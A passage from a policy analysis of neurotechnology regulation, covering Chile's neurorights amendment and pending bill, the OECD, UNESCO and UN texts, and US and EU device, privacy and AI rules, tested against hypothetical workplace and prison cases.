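The amendment's contribution is less clear. Belisario and colleagues argue that ordinary data-protection law already let people demand the deletion of their data and could have settled the whole case. Scholars also disagree about whether the court treated brain recordings as sensitive data, the category with the strictest rules. Amunátegui Perelló thinks it did, whether or not the recordings come from a medical setting. Belisario and colleagues think it left the question open, and Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues write that it could have given the recordings this protection. A worker trying to rely on the ruling would face this uncertainty.

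Belisario and colleagues also regard the case as a "mise en scène" meant to lend legitimacy to the pending bill. Girardi is a doctor, a former president of the Senate and a sponsor of the amendment. Campaigners often arrange test cases, and planning one doesn't make the complaint wrong. But with him as the plaintiff, the judges considered a well-informed man who had freely bought the device, and did not have to decide what happens when an employer makes someone wear one.

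### A headset without a clear regulator

The court sent the headset to the ISP, which concluded in 2024 that it did not have ordinary authority over the device. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains why. Under Chile's rules, as in US and EU law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. Emotiv presented Insight as a product for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment, so the ISP found that it was not a medical device, even though it records brain activity.

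Emotiv advertises that Insight offers performance metrics, detection of facial expressions and "mental commands" as well as recordings. The court's order clearly covered the information Emotiv had stored about Girardi, but neither the court nor the ISP decided who should supervise the scores and profiles that software derives from such recordings.

The amendment's phrase about information from brain activity may well cover a focus score, as Stanford Law School acknowledges. A person harmed by such a score could therefore go to court, as Girardi did. But courts act after the event and one dispute at a time. No agency is clearly responsible for checking beforehand whether a focus score measures focus, or who gets to see it.

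Other laws might eventually fill part of this gap. Chile has passed a new data-protection law, but one critic, Senator Pedro Araya, complained that it was out of date before it took effect (Rivas, 2026, *La advertencia de Pedro Araya (PPD) sobre el proyecto de Protección*). A general AI bill was still going through the Senate in late 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026).

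### What the pending bill would add

The bill's most important change would require companies to register any neurotechnology with the ISP before anyone uses it on people. Amunátegui Perelló describes a simple procedure in which the applicant states the intended uses. A company could no longer avoid the ISP's authority by selling its headset for "wellness", and inspectors could detect function creep by comparing a device's actual uses with its registered ones.

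The other main provisions are:

- Consent (article 4). People would be free to use any permitted neurotechnology. Anyone who wanted to "intervene" in another person with it would need that person's free, informed and specific consent in writing, which the person could revoke. If someone could not consent, their legal representative could do so.
- Reversibility (article 6). Devices without a therapeutic use would have to be essentially reversible.
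- Prohibited uses (article 8). The health authority could restrict or ban uses that unduly affect fundamental rights. The examples are influencing people's behaviour without consent, exploiting the weaknesses of particular groups, extracting data without permission, and harming the brain's ability to develop and adapt, especially in children.
- Liability (article 9). Producers, suppliers and operators would have to compensate consumers for harm even if nobody could prove negligence.
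- Criminal offences. These would include secretly changing someone's will on a particular matter, and altering someone's behaviour to make them commit a crime.

Medical treatment and research would stay under their existing rules on consent and liability, while commercial products would come under the new ones. Amunátegui Perelló approves of this because it brings medical standards to the consumer market without adding paperwork for hospitals and laboratories.

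Article 8 lets the health authority ban harmful uses but does not ban them itself. An employer could therefore keep using a registered device to influence staff until the authority noticed and issued a decision.

Doctors have objected that the bill would go too far. Ruiz, Ramos-Vergara and colleagues (2021), in *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile*, warned of damage to research and patient care. According to Belisario and colleagues, the objection is that a strict consent rule could deny BCIs to patients who cannot communicate in any other way. The bill's definition of neurotechnology is also so broad that it might cover deep brain stimulation, electroconvulsive therapy and the monitoring of patients' brains during surgery. Article 4, in the version Amunátegui Perelló quotes, answers much of this by letting a legal representative consent, but it helps less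 when a stroke patient arrives at hospital unconscious and alone.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously. A committee of the Chamber of Deputies heard presentations on the bill in the week of 6 April 2026, although Belisario and colleagues had thought it unlikely to advance further. The committee scheduled another session for the following week to hear from Yuste and other experts.

### Two cases under Chilean law

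Suppose an employer in Santiago makes its staff wear EEG headsets, and software turns the recordings into a mood score that managers use to assign shifts. Suppose also that doctors implanted a brain stimulator to relieve a patient's depression, and the psychiatric hospital where he is detained changes the setting to make him easier to manage. The table gives a plausible reading of the texts, but a court might read them differently.

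| Provision | Employer's mood score | Stimulator retuned for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment: physical and mental integrity | Doubtful, unless the scoring itself harms the worker | Yes |
| Amendment: brain activity | Yes, for the recording | Yes |
| Amendment: information from brain activity | Yes, probably including the score | Only for any recordings |
| Bill, article 4: specific consent | Unclear, because recording may not count as "intervening" | Yes |
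| Bill, article 8: influence without consent | Yes, if managers use the score to steer behaviour | Yes |
| Bill, article 9: liability to consumers | Unclear whether a worker counts as a consumer | Probably not, if the hospital calls it treatment |

The worker could use the Emotiv ruling to ask a court to order the recordings and scores deleted, but that would not give back the shifts she had lost. The employer could also produce a signed consent form. Article 4 of the bill requires consent to be free, but it doesn't specify whether someone who would lose shifts by refusing can consent freely.

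A cautious employer could avoid brain data by scoring a worker's mood from voice, face or heart rate. The amendment's words about brain activity would then be hard to apply, although the score could be just as intrusive and wrong. The worker would have to rely on general privacy and data-protection law. This is a large gap because many systems for detecting emotion use these signals.

The amendment fits the case of the retuned stimulator much better, because the device acts directly on the patient's brain. He may not need its new wording, though, since the constitution already protected mental integrity before 2021. The bill would help him more, because his consent to treatment for depression would not be specific consent to being made compliant, and he could revoke the consent he gave.

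But the hospital could avoid the bill's restrictions in several ways. It could describe the new setting as therapy, which would exempt the change from the rule on reversibility. If the staff changed the setting openly, they would not be committing the offence of secretly changing someone's will. And if the patient had a legal guardian, the guardian might consent on his behalf. A hospital could therefore use the clause that lets paralysed patients receive BCIs to quieten a difficult patient.

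### Does the mind need new rights?

Yuste wants neurorights to extend well beyond Chile, and in an interview excerpted in Fundación Futuro's *Rafael Yuste* (2021) he proposes adding them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno published their own list in 2017, with rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The argument for both lists is that lawmakers wrote the older rights when nobody could read or alter a brain directly, so those rights may not cover everything that is now possible.

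Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues apply this argument to data-protection laws, which they believe deal with separate pieces of data and pay too little attention to what someone can infer from them. Better software may also extract information from an old recording that nobody could have found when its owner agreed to share it. They concede that reading thoughts and predicting intentions are still either science fiction or confined to the laboratory.

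Critics of neurorights object for different reasons. Bublitz defends a right to mental self-determination but rejects Yuste's list of rights. In a 2022 article, he argued that neuroscientists' expertise does not qualify them to design human rights. The American physician and ethicist Joseph Fins argued the same year that reforms like Chile's concentrate on protecting people from interference, while people with severe brain injuries also need access to devices that might restore their ability to communicate.

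The Chilean critics Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, with Belisario, argue that a new threat to a right does not create a new right. The invention of a weapon, for example, does not change what the right to life means. They prefer to interpret existing rights in light of new technology and to regulate the details through technical guidelines, which officials can revise quickly. They also cite the philosopher Pablo López Silva, who thinks it is a mistake to attribute emotions and freedom to the brain rather than to the whole person. López Silva and Madrid (2022) examined the foundations of the reform.

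Neural data may also be less special than campaigners suggest. De Lora (2026), in *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, asks whether neural data can identify a person as DNA can. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, accept that the data usually can't outside tightly controlled experiments. But this matters little at work, where each headset account is already linked to a named employee.

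The critics seem right that most of the protection already existed in law. They are also right that singling out the brain is risky, since an employer can switch to voice analysis instead. Their argument is weaker on enforcement. Chile had rights to privacy and mental integrity for decades before anyone used them to make a company delete brain recordings. The new wording probably made that lawsuit easier to bring and to win, though nobody can know whether Girardi would have won without it.

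### Proposals elsewhere in Latin America

Legislators in several other Latin American countries have since proposed their own laws. In Mexico, Lagunes Soto Ruíz (2024) proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology, the *Ley General de Neuroderechos y Neurotecnologías*. Amunátegui Perelló describes a narrower Brazilian bill that would classify neural data as sensitive and require express, specific consent to collect them.

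In Argentina, a 2022 bill would have let criminal courts admit brain imaging as evidence, giving the state a new use for the technology. Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (2025) would instead protect brain activity, mental privacy, mental identity, cognitive liberty and neural data. It would regulate devices that stimulate or alter neural signals as well as those that record them.

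## What do UNESCO, the OECD and the United Nations ask of governments?

UNESCO, the OECD and the UN Secretary-General all ask governments to stop people from using neurotechnology to coerce others, but none can make a government comply. The OECD's 2019 text is the mildest. UNESCO's November 2025 text has the most detail on workplaces and schools, and covers signals such as heart rate as well as brain recordings. The Secretary-General's 2026 report is the strictest, but deals mainly with police, courts and prisons.

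### The OECD Recommendation of 2019

In December 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology, the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment but are not legally bound by it.

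The Recommendation defines neurotechnology as any device or procedure for examining, altering or imitating the structure and workings of a person's nervous system. This covers both sensors and stimulators. The Recommendation's purpose is responsible innovation "for health", and it defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so even a device that made a healthy worker more cheerful could count as a health product.

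The drafters foresaw function creep. The preamble notes that people can use neurotechnology developed for health "in unintended manners", and that interpretations of brain data could influence decisions outside the clinic.

Eight of the OECD's nine principles cover responsible innovation, safety, inclusion, scientific collaboration, public debate, capable oversight bodies, the protection of brain data, and trust. The ninth is to anticipate and monitor unintended use and misuse. Under it, among other things, the OECD asks governments, companies and researchers to prevent activities that influence people's decisions by "purposely affecting freedom and self-determination". The examples include intrusive surveillance, assessing people without consent, and manipulating brain states or behaviour.

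A psychiatric hospital that retuned a patient's stimulator to make him compliant would clearly fit that description. A haulage company whose fatigue software gradually came to be used to rank drivers might not, because nobody there set out to affect anyone's freedom. Timing is also a problem, because the ninth principle calls for mechanisms to prevent harmful unintended uses before deployment, and function creep mostly happens afterwards. The principle's heading mentions monitoring, but none of its four clauses requires anyone to reassess a device when its use changes. Another principle calls for long-term monitoring, but only of safety and security.

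The principle on data calls for policies that stop others from using personal brain data to discriminate against people or exclude them, especially in commerce, legal processes, employment and insurance. "Personal brain data" means data about the structure or functioning of an identifiable person's brain, so a mood score that software derived from someone's voice would probably not count.

The Recommendation required the responsible OECD committee to report on implementation within five years, by December 2024. In April that year, the OECD published a guide for policymakers, the *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024). It may help governments that already want to act, but it isn't evidence that any of them changed a law.

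### What the OECD found about neurodata

The OECD returned to the subject in October 2026 with a paper on governing neurodata, its term for neural data and related information. The paper provides analysis and advice but, unlike an OECD Recommendation, carries no political commitment. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, it draws on a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six OECD countries. The firms sorted their data into four categories. One was "inferred data", which could include an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions.

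Christina Michelakaki, an OECD policy analyst, said governance becomes harder as data pass between organisations and are put to different uses. The paper therefore recommends clearer rules on who is responsible for the data and how the law classifies them. It also recommends common standards, secure ways of sharing data, and more international cooperation. Easier sharing would help researchers, but it would also make it easier for recordings to reach people who want to use them for other purposes, so the rules on what the data may be used for would have to improve at the same time.

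The 16 firms had dealt with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with data-protection authorities. Jared Genser, who co-wrote the Neurorights Foundation's audit of 30 companies, considered this the most interesting finding. The sample is small, and some firms may have had no reason to contact a data-protection authority. Still, a device regulator mainly checks whether a product is safe and works, so it is less likely to notice if an insurer starts buying the scores.

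### The UNESCO Recommendation of 2025

The 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, negotiated its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology word by word. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* describes a process that began in 2021 and drew on more than 8,000 contributions. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and Nita Farahany, the legal scholar who wrote about SmartCap, chaired the expert group. The text took effect on 12 November 2025. It guides national policy but is not binding.

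UNESCO's national commissions for Canada, Germany and the UK published a summary in January 2026. It paraphrases the numbered paragraphs, so its verbs only roughly indicate how firm each paragraph is.

The summary describes neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the human nervous system. Unusually, the Recommendation also covers data from other sources if someone can use them to infer a mental state. The examples are eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance. This closes a large gap in Chile's amendment, which an employer could avoid by replacing headsets with heart monitors.

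Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi in the Emotiv case, would go further. The title of The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) suggests that he wants rules to depend on how data are used rather than on their source. Such rules are well suited to function creep, since a recording may stay the same while its use changes. But somebody has to find out how companies and employers are using the data.

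The Recommendation is much firmer on some subjects than on others:

| Subject | What governments should do, according to the summary | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Social control and "coercive behavioural conformity" | Ensure that nobody uses neurotechnology for either | Prohibition |
| Surveillance of mental states | Ensure that it is not arbitrary or unlawful | Partial prohibition |
| Coercion to use neurotechnology, explicit or implicit | Prohibit it, with particular attention to vulnerable groups | Prohibition |
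| Neurotechnology at work | Allow it only if workers opt in, can opt out at any time, and share in the decision | Permission with conditions |
| Workers' neural data and inferences | Stop employers from using them for purposes workers have not agreed to | Prohibition unless workers agree |
| Improving the performance of healthy children | Keep non-therapeutic neurotechnology out of it | Prohibition |
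| Other uses in education | Limit them to well-justified uses and set up oversight | Caution |
| Recommender systems, nudging, marketing during sleep, closed-loop environments | Address the ethical and human-rights questions | Caution |
| Enhancement | Ensure that policies do not increase inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise dignity | Caution |

The most useful rule against function creep bars employers from using the data for purposes workers have not agreed to. An employer who introduced headbands to prevent accidents, for example, could not later consult the scores when deciding on promotions unless the workers agreed to that as well. Employers would also need workers' explicit approval and a legal basis to share the data outside the business.

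According to the summary, monitoring can create implicit pressure to comply, so the requirement for joint decisions with workers and their representatives may matter more than the opt-in. A union can reject a mood score without making any one employee look as if they have something to hide.

The rules for schools would probably have excluded the headbands in Jinhua, which were meant to improve ordinary pupils' attention. But the Recommendation says neurotechnology in education should focus on mental health and well-being instead of academic performance. A school could claim to be following that advice if it monitored pupils' moods and told the unhappy ones to use a calming device. The pupils' main protection would then be their right to decide without pressure from the school or their classmates.

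The Recommendation is surprisingly mild on manipulation. It asks governments to "address" the questions raised by nudging, content recommendation systems, and marketing to people while they sleep or dream, which a government could do by commissioning a study. Yet some of these practices need no surgery and little new hardware. NextSense earbuds, for example, already play sound to sleeping people, though not for marketing. The Recommendation does ask for firmer rules on products that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system, and for easy ways to opt out of neural sensors in devices such as smart glasses and earbuds.

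The summary also urges only caution about closed-loop environments, such as a virtual world that changes in response to a player's brain signals. It presents deep brain stimulation as valuable medical treatment and describes no separate rule on who may choose the target of a closed-loop implant, which leaves that question to the general prohibitions on coercion and social control. The paragraph on enhancement is about inequality, discrimination and dignity, so someone who feels pressure to accept an enhancement because colleagues have would also need to rely on those prohibitions and would have to argue that the pressure amounts to implicit coercion.

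### The UN Secretary-General's report of 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further on coercion in a report to the General Assembly (A/81/351) dated 27 August 2026. The Assembly had asked for the report in December 2024 as part of a series on human rights in the administration of justice. According to Global Issues, the report describes neurotechnology as technology that measures, monitors, analyses, predicts or modulates the nervous system. The report does not bind governments or set a timetable.

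The report warns that "expansion beyond clinical settings into investigative, judicial and correctional contexts introduces significant risks", as quoted in *The UN warns about 'mind-reading' technology* (Klawans, 2026). Claudia Fuentes Julio, the UN official who presented the report in October, complained that courts reuse data developed for medicine without proper safeguards, according to IPS's *Avances en neurotecnología pueden amenazar los derechos humanos* (2026). For now, the most common legal use is fairly conventional, with lawyers presenting brain scans as medical or expert evidence about a person's disability or mental capacity.

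Inside BCI counts ten recommendations to states. Five of them deal with coercion, abuse, consent, evidence and data:

- Coercion. States should prohibit compulsory or coercive use in the justice system. This includes brain-based lie detection, predicting behaviour, software that claims to read thoughts or memories, arbitrary or unlawful monitoring of the mind, and neuromodulation.
- Abuse. States should ban neurotechnology as a means of torture or ill-treatment, and for any kind of social control or coercive behavioural conformity. Courts should not admit neural data that someone obtained through such abuse.
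- Consent. Any use needs consent that is free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable. The person must learn all the risks and have an independent lawyer of their own choosing and a route to redress.
- Evidence. Independent scientists should check whether a method is valid and reliable, and whether it suits the people and setting concerned, before a court relies on it.
- Data. Neural data should have the highest level of legal protection, with limits on selling, keeping and reusing them.

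The remaining recommendations include a regulatory framework for both the companies that develop neurotechnology for the justice system and the authorities that use it. Guterres also wants states to press companies to examine how their products affect human rights.

Including neuromodulation is important because much of the public debate is about reading minds. A prison could use stimulation to keep inmates calm without decoding their thoughts, and the Spanish experiments did not use brain recordings to guide the current. Voluntary trials like those could continue under the recommendations, but researchers would have to meet much stricter consent requirements.

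That test is based on the premise that justice settings are constrained and coercive, so any claim that a person in one has consented should face rigorous scrutiny and the highest evidentiary standard. The Michigan court reasoned similarly about John Doe, but the UN report accepts that a detained person's consent may be valid, which the court ruled out for experimental psychosurgery.

The report's main limit is its scope. Its recommendations on neural data would protect people more widely, but its ban on coercive neuromodulation concerns the administration of justice and would not apply to employers. It is also unclear how far the ban would apply to psychiatric hospitals that hold people under mental-health law.

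### A court offers release in exchange for an implant

Suppose a man is in prison for a series of assaults, and a court offers to release him three years early if he accepts an adaptive implant. The device would detect a brain pattern that precedes his rages and respond by stimulating his brain. His probation officer would receive its logs, and he would go back to prison if he switched it off. No implant has been shown to do this, but the case is a useful test of the three texts.

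Under the OECD Recommendation, he could object that the court was manipulating his brain states and that his consent was inadequate. The court could answer that he would have more freedom outside prison than in it. Ligthart and colleagues made a similar argument about an implant for sexual offenders. The court could add that the OECD's definition of health includes social well-being. A government could probably run the scheme and still say it respected the Recommendation.

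UNESCO's text is harder to get around because it rejects implicit as well as explicit coercion, and the implant is meant to make the man behave as the state wants. The court's best answer would be that the device is therapy, which the Recommendation encourages. That would be unconvincing if no doctor would have offered him the operation without the court's involvement.

The UN report names both the setting and the technique, so the remaining question is whether the offer is coercive. That depends mainly on the requirement that consent be revocable. If the man would spend three years in prison for withdrawing consent, he is not free to withdraw it in any ordinary sense. If he can switch off the implant and stay free, his consent is revocable, but the court can no longer make his freedom conditional on the implant. Read strictly, the standard therefore rules out the exchange but not the implant.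 The court could first decide on his release on other grounds, then leave any treatment to him and an independent doctor.

The report's starting point, that justice settings are themselves coercive, favours the strict reading, but a looser one is possible. The philosopher Ryberg might say that the offer had taken nothing from the man, in which case an independent lawyer and a thorough hearing might be enough.

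If the probation officer produced the logs to show that the man was becoming dangerous again, the court would need independent evidence that the signal indicated danger in people like him. That evidence would be difficult to get if the signal was as specific to him as Sarah's mood biomarker was to her.

A legislature might try to justify the scheme by writing it into law. TechEthos, an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, holds that states cannot compel people to use neurotechnology except in limited circumstances set by law. Guterres's proposed ban on compulsory neuromodulation in the justice system has no such exception.

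### Vague wording and early rules

Critics can fairly call parts of these texts vague. "Social control" could describe a secret police force or a speeding fine. UNESCO's summary gives enforcing political opinions as an example of coercive conformity, which is easy to recognise. A mood score that affects a worker's shifts is harder to classify, and an employer would not call it social control. The bans on "arbitrary or unlawful" surveillance also leave much to national law, although in human-rights law a measure can be arbitrary even when a statute allows it.

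Some vagueness is needed to get 194 countries to agree, and general wording can cover devices that nobody has invented yet. But the vaguest parts tend to concern the most likely problems. Countries can agree more easily on banning brain-based torture than on how far a games company may adjust a virtual world to keep someone playing.

Another criticism is that the texts are ahead of the science. Much of the publicity about A/81/351 concerned mind-reading, although Klawans notes that people's inner thoughts are mostly safe for now. Warnings about mind-reading can make weak products seem powerful. In its own principles, the OECD asks people to avoid both negative and positive hype about neurotechnology.

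That criticism has less force against the recommendations themselves. Guterres wants to ban the coercive use of applications that are *claimed* to read thoughts, and an innocent person can still go to prison because of the use of one that fails to read them. Indian police have used BEOS for years without waiting for independent scientists to validate it. The scientific review demanded in the UN report would help in this situation.

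Rules on mood control are more clearly early, because no court has a proven implant to offer. One advantage of acting now is that no prison service yet depends on such a device and no company relies on selling them for its income. But an early rule can also restrict the wrong things. If ethics committees treated every detained person's consent as worthless, prisoners could lose access to effective treatments that they wanted. For this reason, the UN's demand for strong proof of consent is better than a complete ban, provided that some people can meet the standard.

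### Does soft law lead to real law?

Lawyers call texts like these soft law, meaning standards that influence governments without binding them. Supporters of these texts expect legislators, regulators and judges to borrow from them later. According to ИноСМИ's *Антиутопия близко* (2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, Jeremy Laurence of the UN human rights office argues that the Secretary-General's report lets states set clear rules before neurotechnology becomes routine in investigations, courts and prisons.

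Soft law may also help judges apply existing rights. In *Analysing brains and minds from neurotechnology to new human rights*, Ligthart (2022) argues that established rights, such as privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought, already cover most of these threats if courts interpret them reasonably and work out what they mean for new technology. The UN Human Rights Council seems to agree. According to *Guiding principles for states on human rights*, it asked its advisory committee in April 2025 for guidelines on applying the existing framework to neurotechnology. A judge deciding whether someone in custody consented freely could draw on the UN standard without any new statute.

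There is some precedent for turning soft law into national law. Infomediu reports that UNESCO is helping more than 80 countries write earlier principles, apparently those on AI, into national law and plans similar support for neurotechnology. But help with drafting does not guarantee that countries will pass the laws or enforce them.

The record so far doesn't show that soft law on neurotechnology came first. Chile's senators proposed their amendment less than a year after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, but they took the rights in their motion from Yuste and his colleagues. The amendment, the Emotiv ruling and the first US state laws on neural data all preceded UNESCO's text. UNESCO and the UN may have learned more from national lawmakers than those lawmakers learned from them.

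The international texts could still help to spread those ideas to countries without campaigners like Girardi or Yuste. The UK's data-protection regulator plans to consult on guidance about neurodata in early 2027, according to LaCasse. If that guidance treated a stress score from a watch as seriously as one from a headset, as UNESCO recommends, it would be an early sign that the texts were influencing regulators with the power to enforce rules.

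## What do medical-device, AI and privacy rules cover, and what do they miss?

Existing rules tightly control the sale of brain implants but put far fewer limits on who may choose what an implant targets. US and EU regulators would want clinical evidence before a company could sell an implant for depression, and EU law bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools. But a headband that only monitors its wearer can often avoid medical-device regulation altogether, and most US laws on neural data do not apply when software infers a person's mood from their pulse or voice instead.

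Suppose a company writes software that estimates mood from brain signals and responds when the estimate falls below a target. The company first builds the software into an implant for severe depression. It then sells a stimulating headband, which passes a weak current through the scalp, and a cheaper sensing headband, which only displays a mood score. Finally, a haulage company buys the sensing headband for its drivers.

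### How a manufacturer's claims decide which rules apply

A product's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer declares for it, which regulators determine from labels, instructions and advertising. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) quotes the US definition of a medical device as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or "to affect the structure or any function of the body". The last part is broad enough to include a brain-stimulation headband marketed to healthy people only as a way to feel calm.

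The main EU definition of a medical device requires a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. A stimulation headband sold for calm has no such purpose, so the EU had to bring these products under device law through a separate list. The sensing headband, sold without medical claims, would mostly fall outside device law in both the EU and the US, much as Emotiv's headset did in Chile.

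Relying on declared purposes makes some sense, because a regulator can test a product against a specific claim but not against every possible use. But the rule applies mainly to manufacturers, whereas function creep often begins with a buyer.

EU law partly covers changes of use. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a medical device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The AI Act has a similar rule for a buyer who uses an ordinary AI system for a purpose the Act classes as high-risk. A haulage company that turned meditation software into a tool for allocating shifts could take on a developer's duties, but enforcement would depend on someone noticing the change.

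### What the FDA would ask about the implant

The implant would normally need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route, which requires the company to provide evidence that the device is safe and effective for its claimed use. That is a serious obstacle for anyone selling DBS for depression, because two sham-controlled trials have failed.

Devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States have an easier route to market. The company must show that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, but does not have to prove effectiveness. DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder reached American patients this way in 2009.

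The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), sets out the extra questions that closed loops raise. Its examples are mostly hospital equipment, such as ventilators and machines that adjust anaesthetic in response to EEG. The FDA notes that parts of the guidance may apply to implanted neurostimulators, but that long-term use may raise further issues.

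Some of the FDA's advice is directly relevant to mood control. It recommends that manufacturers consider whether patients will be able to change the target, and whether technicians or others can configure the device. It also recommends that they describe the range of possible settings and explain whether the software chooses the target. A company that followed this advice would at least have to tell the FDA who controlled the implant.

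The FDA also wants evidence that the measured signal reflects what the device is supposed to control. Its example is a machine that gives oxygen to newborn babies. The machine is meant to control oxygen in the arteries, but its sensor estimates that level from outside the body, so the manufacturer needs to know how closely the estimate matches the actual level in the babies who will use the machine. This is harder to establish for a mood implant, because there is no blood test for mood to check the estimate against.

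As another example, if doctors in a clinical study adjusted a drug once an hour, software that adjusts it more often may have different effects, even if it follows the same rules. By the same reasoning, a trial in which psychiatrists changed stimulation every few weeks would be weak evidence for an implant that changes it every few seconds.

The hazards in the guidance are mostly technical faults and human errors, such as a drifting sensor or a clinician who trusts the automation too much. The FDA does ask manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. But the implant could pass all these checks, work as designed, and still be used to keep someone calm for a parole board.

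### Updates approved in advance

Developers want to improve AI software after approval, but a full review of every update would be slow. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

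The FDA advises companies to keep such changes within the device's intended use. The implant's maker might therefore get permission to retrain the model that estimates mood on data from more patients, but not to turn a depression treatment into a way of keeping healthy staff cheerful.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. In the hypothetical update described earlier, new software scored the same brain activity ten points lower, which doubled the starting current while the target stayed at 50. If the plan tested only whether scores still distinguished a patient's worse days from her better ones, the update would pass, because every score would have dropped by the same amount. A test that also compared the current before and after the update would detect the increase. How well such a plan protects patients depends on its tests, which patients may never see.

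### Why off-label use is largely outside the FDA's control

The FDA controls which devices companies may sell and what they may claim for them, but US law prevents it from interfering when a practitioner uses a legally marketed device to treat any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A psychiatrist could therefore reprogram an approved epilepsy implant to treat a patient's irritability without asking the FDA, although the manufacturer could not advertise the implant for that use.

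There are good reasons for this freedom. Companies rarely run trials for every rare condition or age group, and some patients would have no treatment if doctors had to wait for approval. Medical boards, hospital committees and malpractice suits also restrain doctors. These checks work best when a patient can complain, but a detained patient may find that difficult.

A prison doctor who retuned an inmate's implant on the governor's orders would be serving the prison more than the patient, and a court could decide that the word "legitimate" excluded such a case from the exemption. The FDA could also try to ban that use under the power Congress gave it after the ruling on electric shocks, but it would first have to find out about the use and would probably not act quickly.

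### The wellness exemption

The sensing headband would face much lighter regulation. In January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 policy on general wellness products, which are low-risk products sold only to support a healthy lifestyle. Under the new policy, the agency does not intend to examine whether these products are medical devices, or to enforce the device rules if they are.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a product qualifies:

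| Product and claim | Covered by the wellness policy? |
|---|---|
| Software that plays music to "manage stress" | Yes |
| Software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which may help with "living well with anxiety" | Yes |
| A product that helps treat an anxiety disorder | No, because it claims to treat a disease |
| A neurostimulator that improves memory | No, because electrical stimulation is not low-risk |

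The policy allows non-invasive sensors that estimate measures such as heart rate variability, and lets companies relate the results to stress or recovery. Companies may also claim to improve concentration, decision-making, learning capacity and "instruction following", all of which might appeal to an employer or a school.

The FDA requires validation for readings that imitate clinical ones, such as blood pressure. A mood score on a company's own scale from 0 to 100 doesn't imitate any clinical reading, so it appears to need no validation. This is odd because blood pressure is much easier to measure than mood. The FDA warns that qualifying for the policy is not evidence that a product works.

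"Low risk" here refers to safety, for instance whether a product pierces the skin or could burn it. Losing a promotion because of a wrong score does not count as a risk. A product that sends information to other people can still qualify. One of the FDA's examples of acceptable software alerts a family member when the user eats badly.

The exemption is reasonable for someone who buys a headband out of curiosity, because a wrong score does little harm and full reviews of every sleep tracker would waste the FDA's time. But it still applies when a haulage company buys the same headband for drivers who would rather not wear it.

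The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, could act if the maker lied about the headband's accuracy or misused the data. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to judge unfair or deceptive practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. An employer that told its drivers exactly how it would use their scores would not be deceiving them.

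### European device law and Annex XVI

In Europe, the Medical Device Regulation puts implants like this in its highest risk class, so an independent assessor, known as a notified body, has to examine the evidence before the company can sell one.

Annex XVI of the regulation extends device law to certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and equipment that changes brain activity with electrical currents, magnetic fields or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the skull. In 2022 the European Commission put this brain-stimulation equipment in the highest risk class, so the stimulating headband would be in the same class as the implant, even if the company marketed it only as a way to feel calm. Some products already on sale have until the end of the decade to comply fully.

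Annex XVI closes much of the wellness loophole for stimulators, but only for the techniques it lists. It does not cover headbands that only read EEG or earbuds that use sound to deepen sleep. Focused ultrasound can change brain activity through the skull, but because it uses sound waves, a non-medical version would probably not be covered either.

Annex XVI mainly covers whether a product is safe and performs as its maker claims. An employer could still pressure its staff to wear the stimulating headband even if it met those requirements. Device law also leaves off-label treatment largely to national rules on medical practice, so a European hospital that retuned a patient's implant would raise much the same problem as an American one.

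### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion must be serious enough to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The Act's preamble mentions that brain-computer interfaces could make such manipulation easier.

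An implant could plausibly fall under this ban. Sarah could not feel the pulses that relieved her depression, so a hospital could in principle use similar pulses to change a patient's behaviour without the patient noticing. The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, including those on consent. The hospital would probably argue that it was treating the patient, and the case would depend on whether the court accepted that argument.

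The ban protects the haulage company's drivers much less. They know they are wearing headbands and that they will lose shifts if their scores are low, so nobody is deceiving them. A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but needing a job might not qualify, and this ban also requires significant harm.

### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

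The Act's ban on emotion recognition fits the drivers' case better. It prohibits the sale or use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody has to prove manipulation or harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

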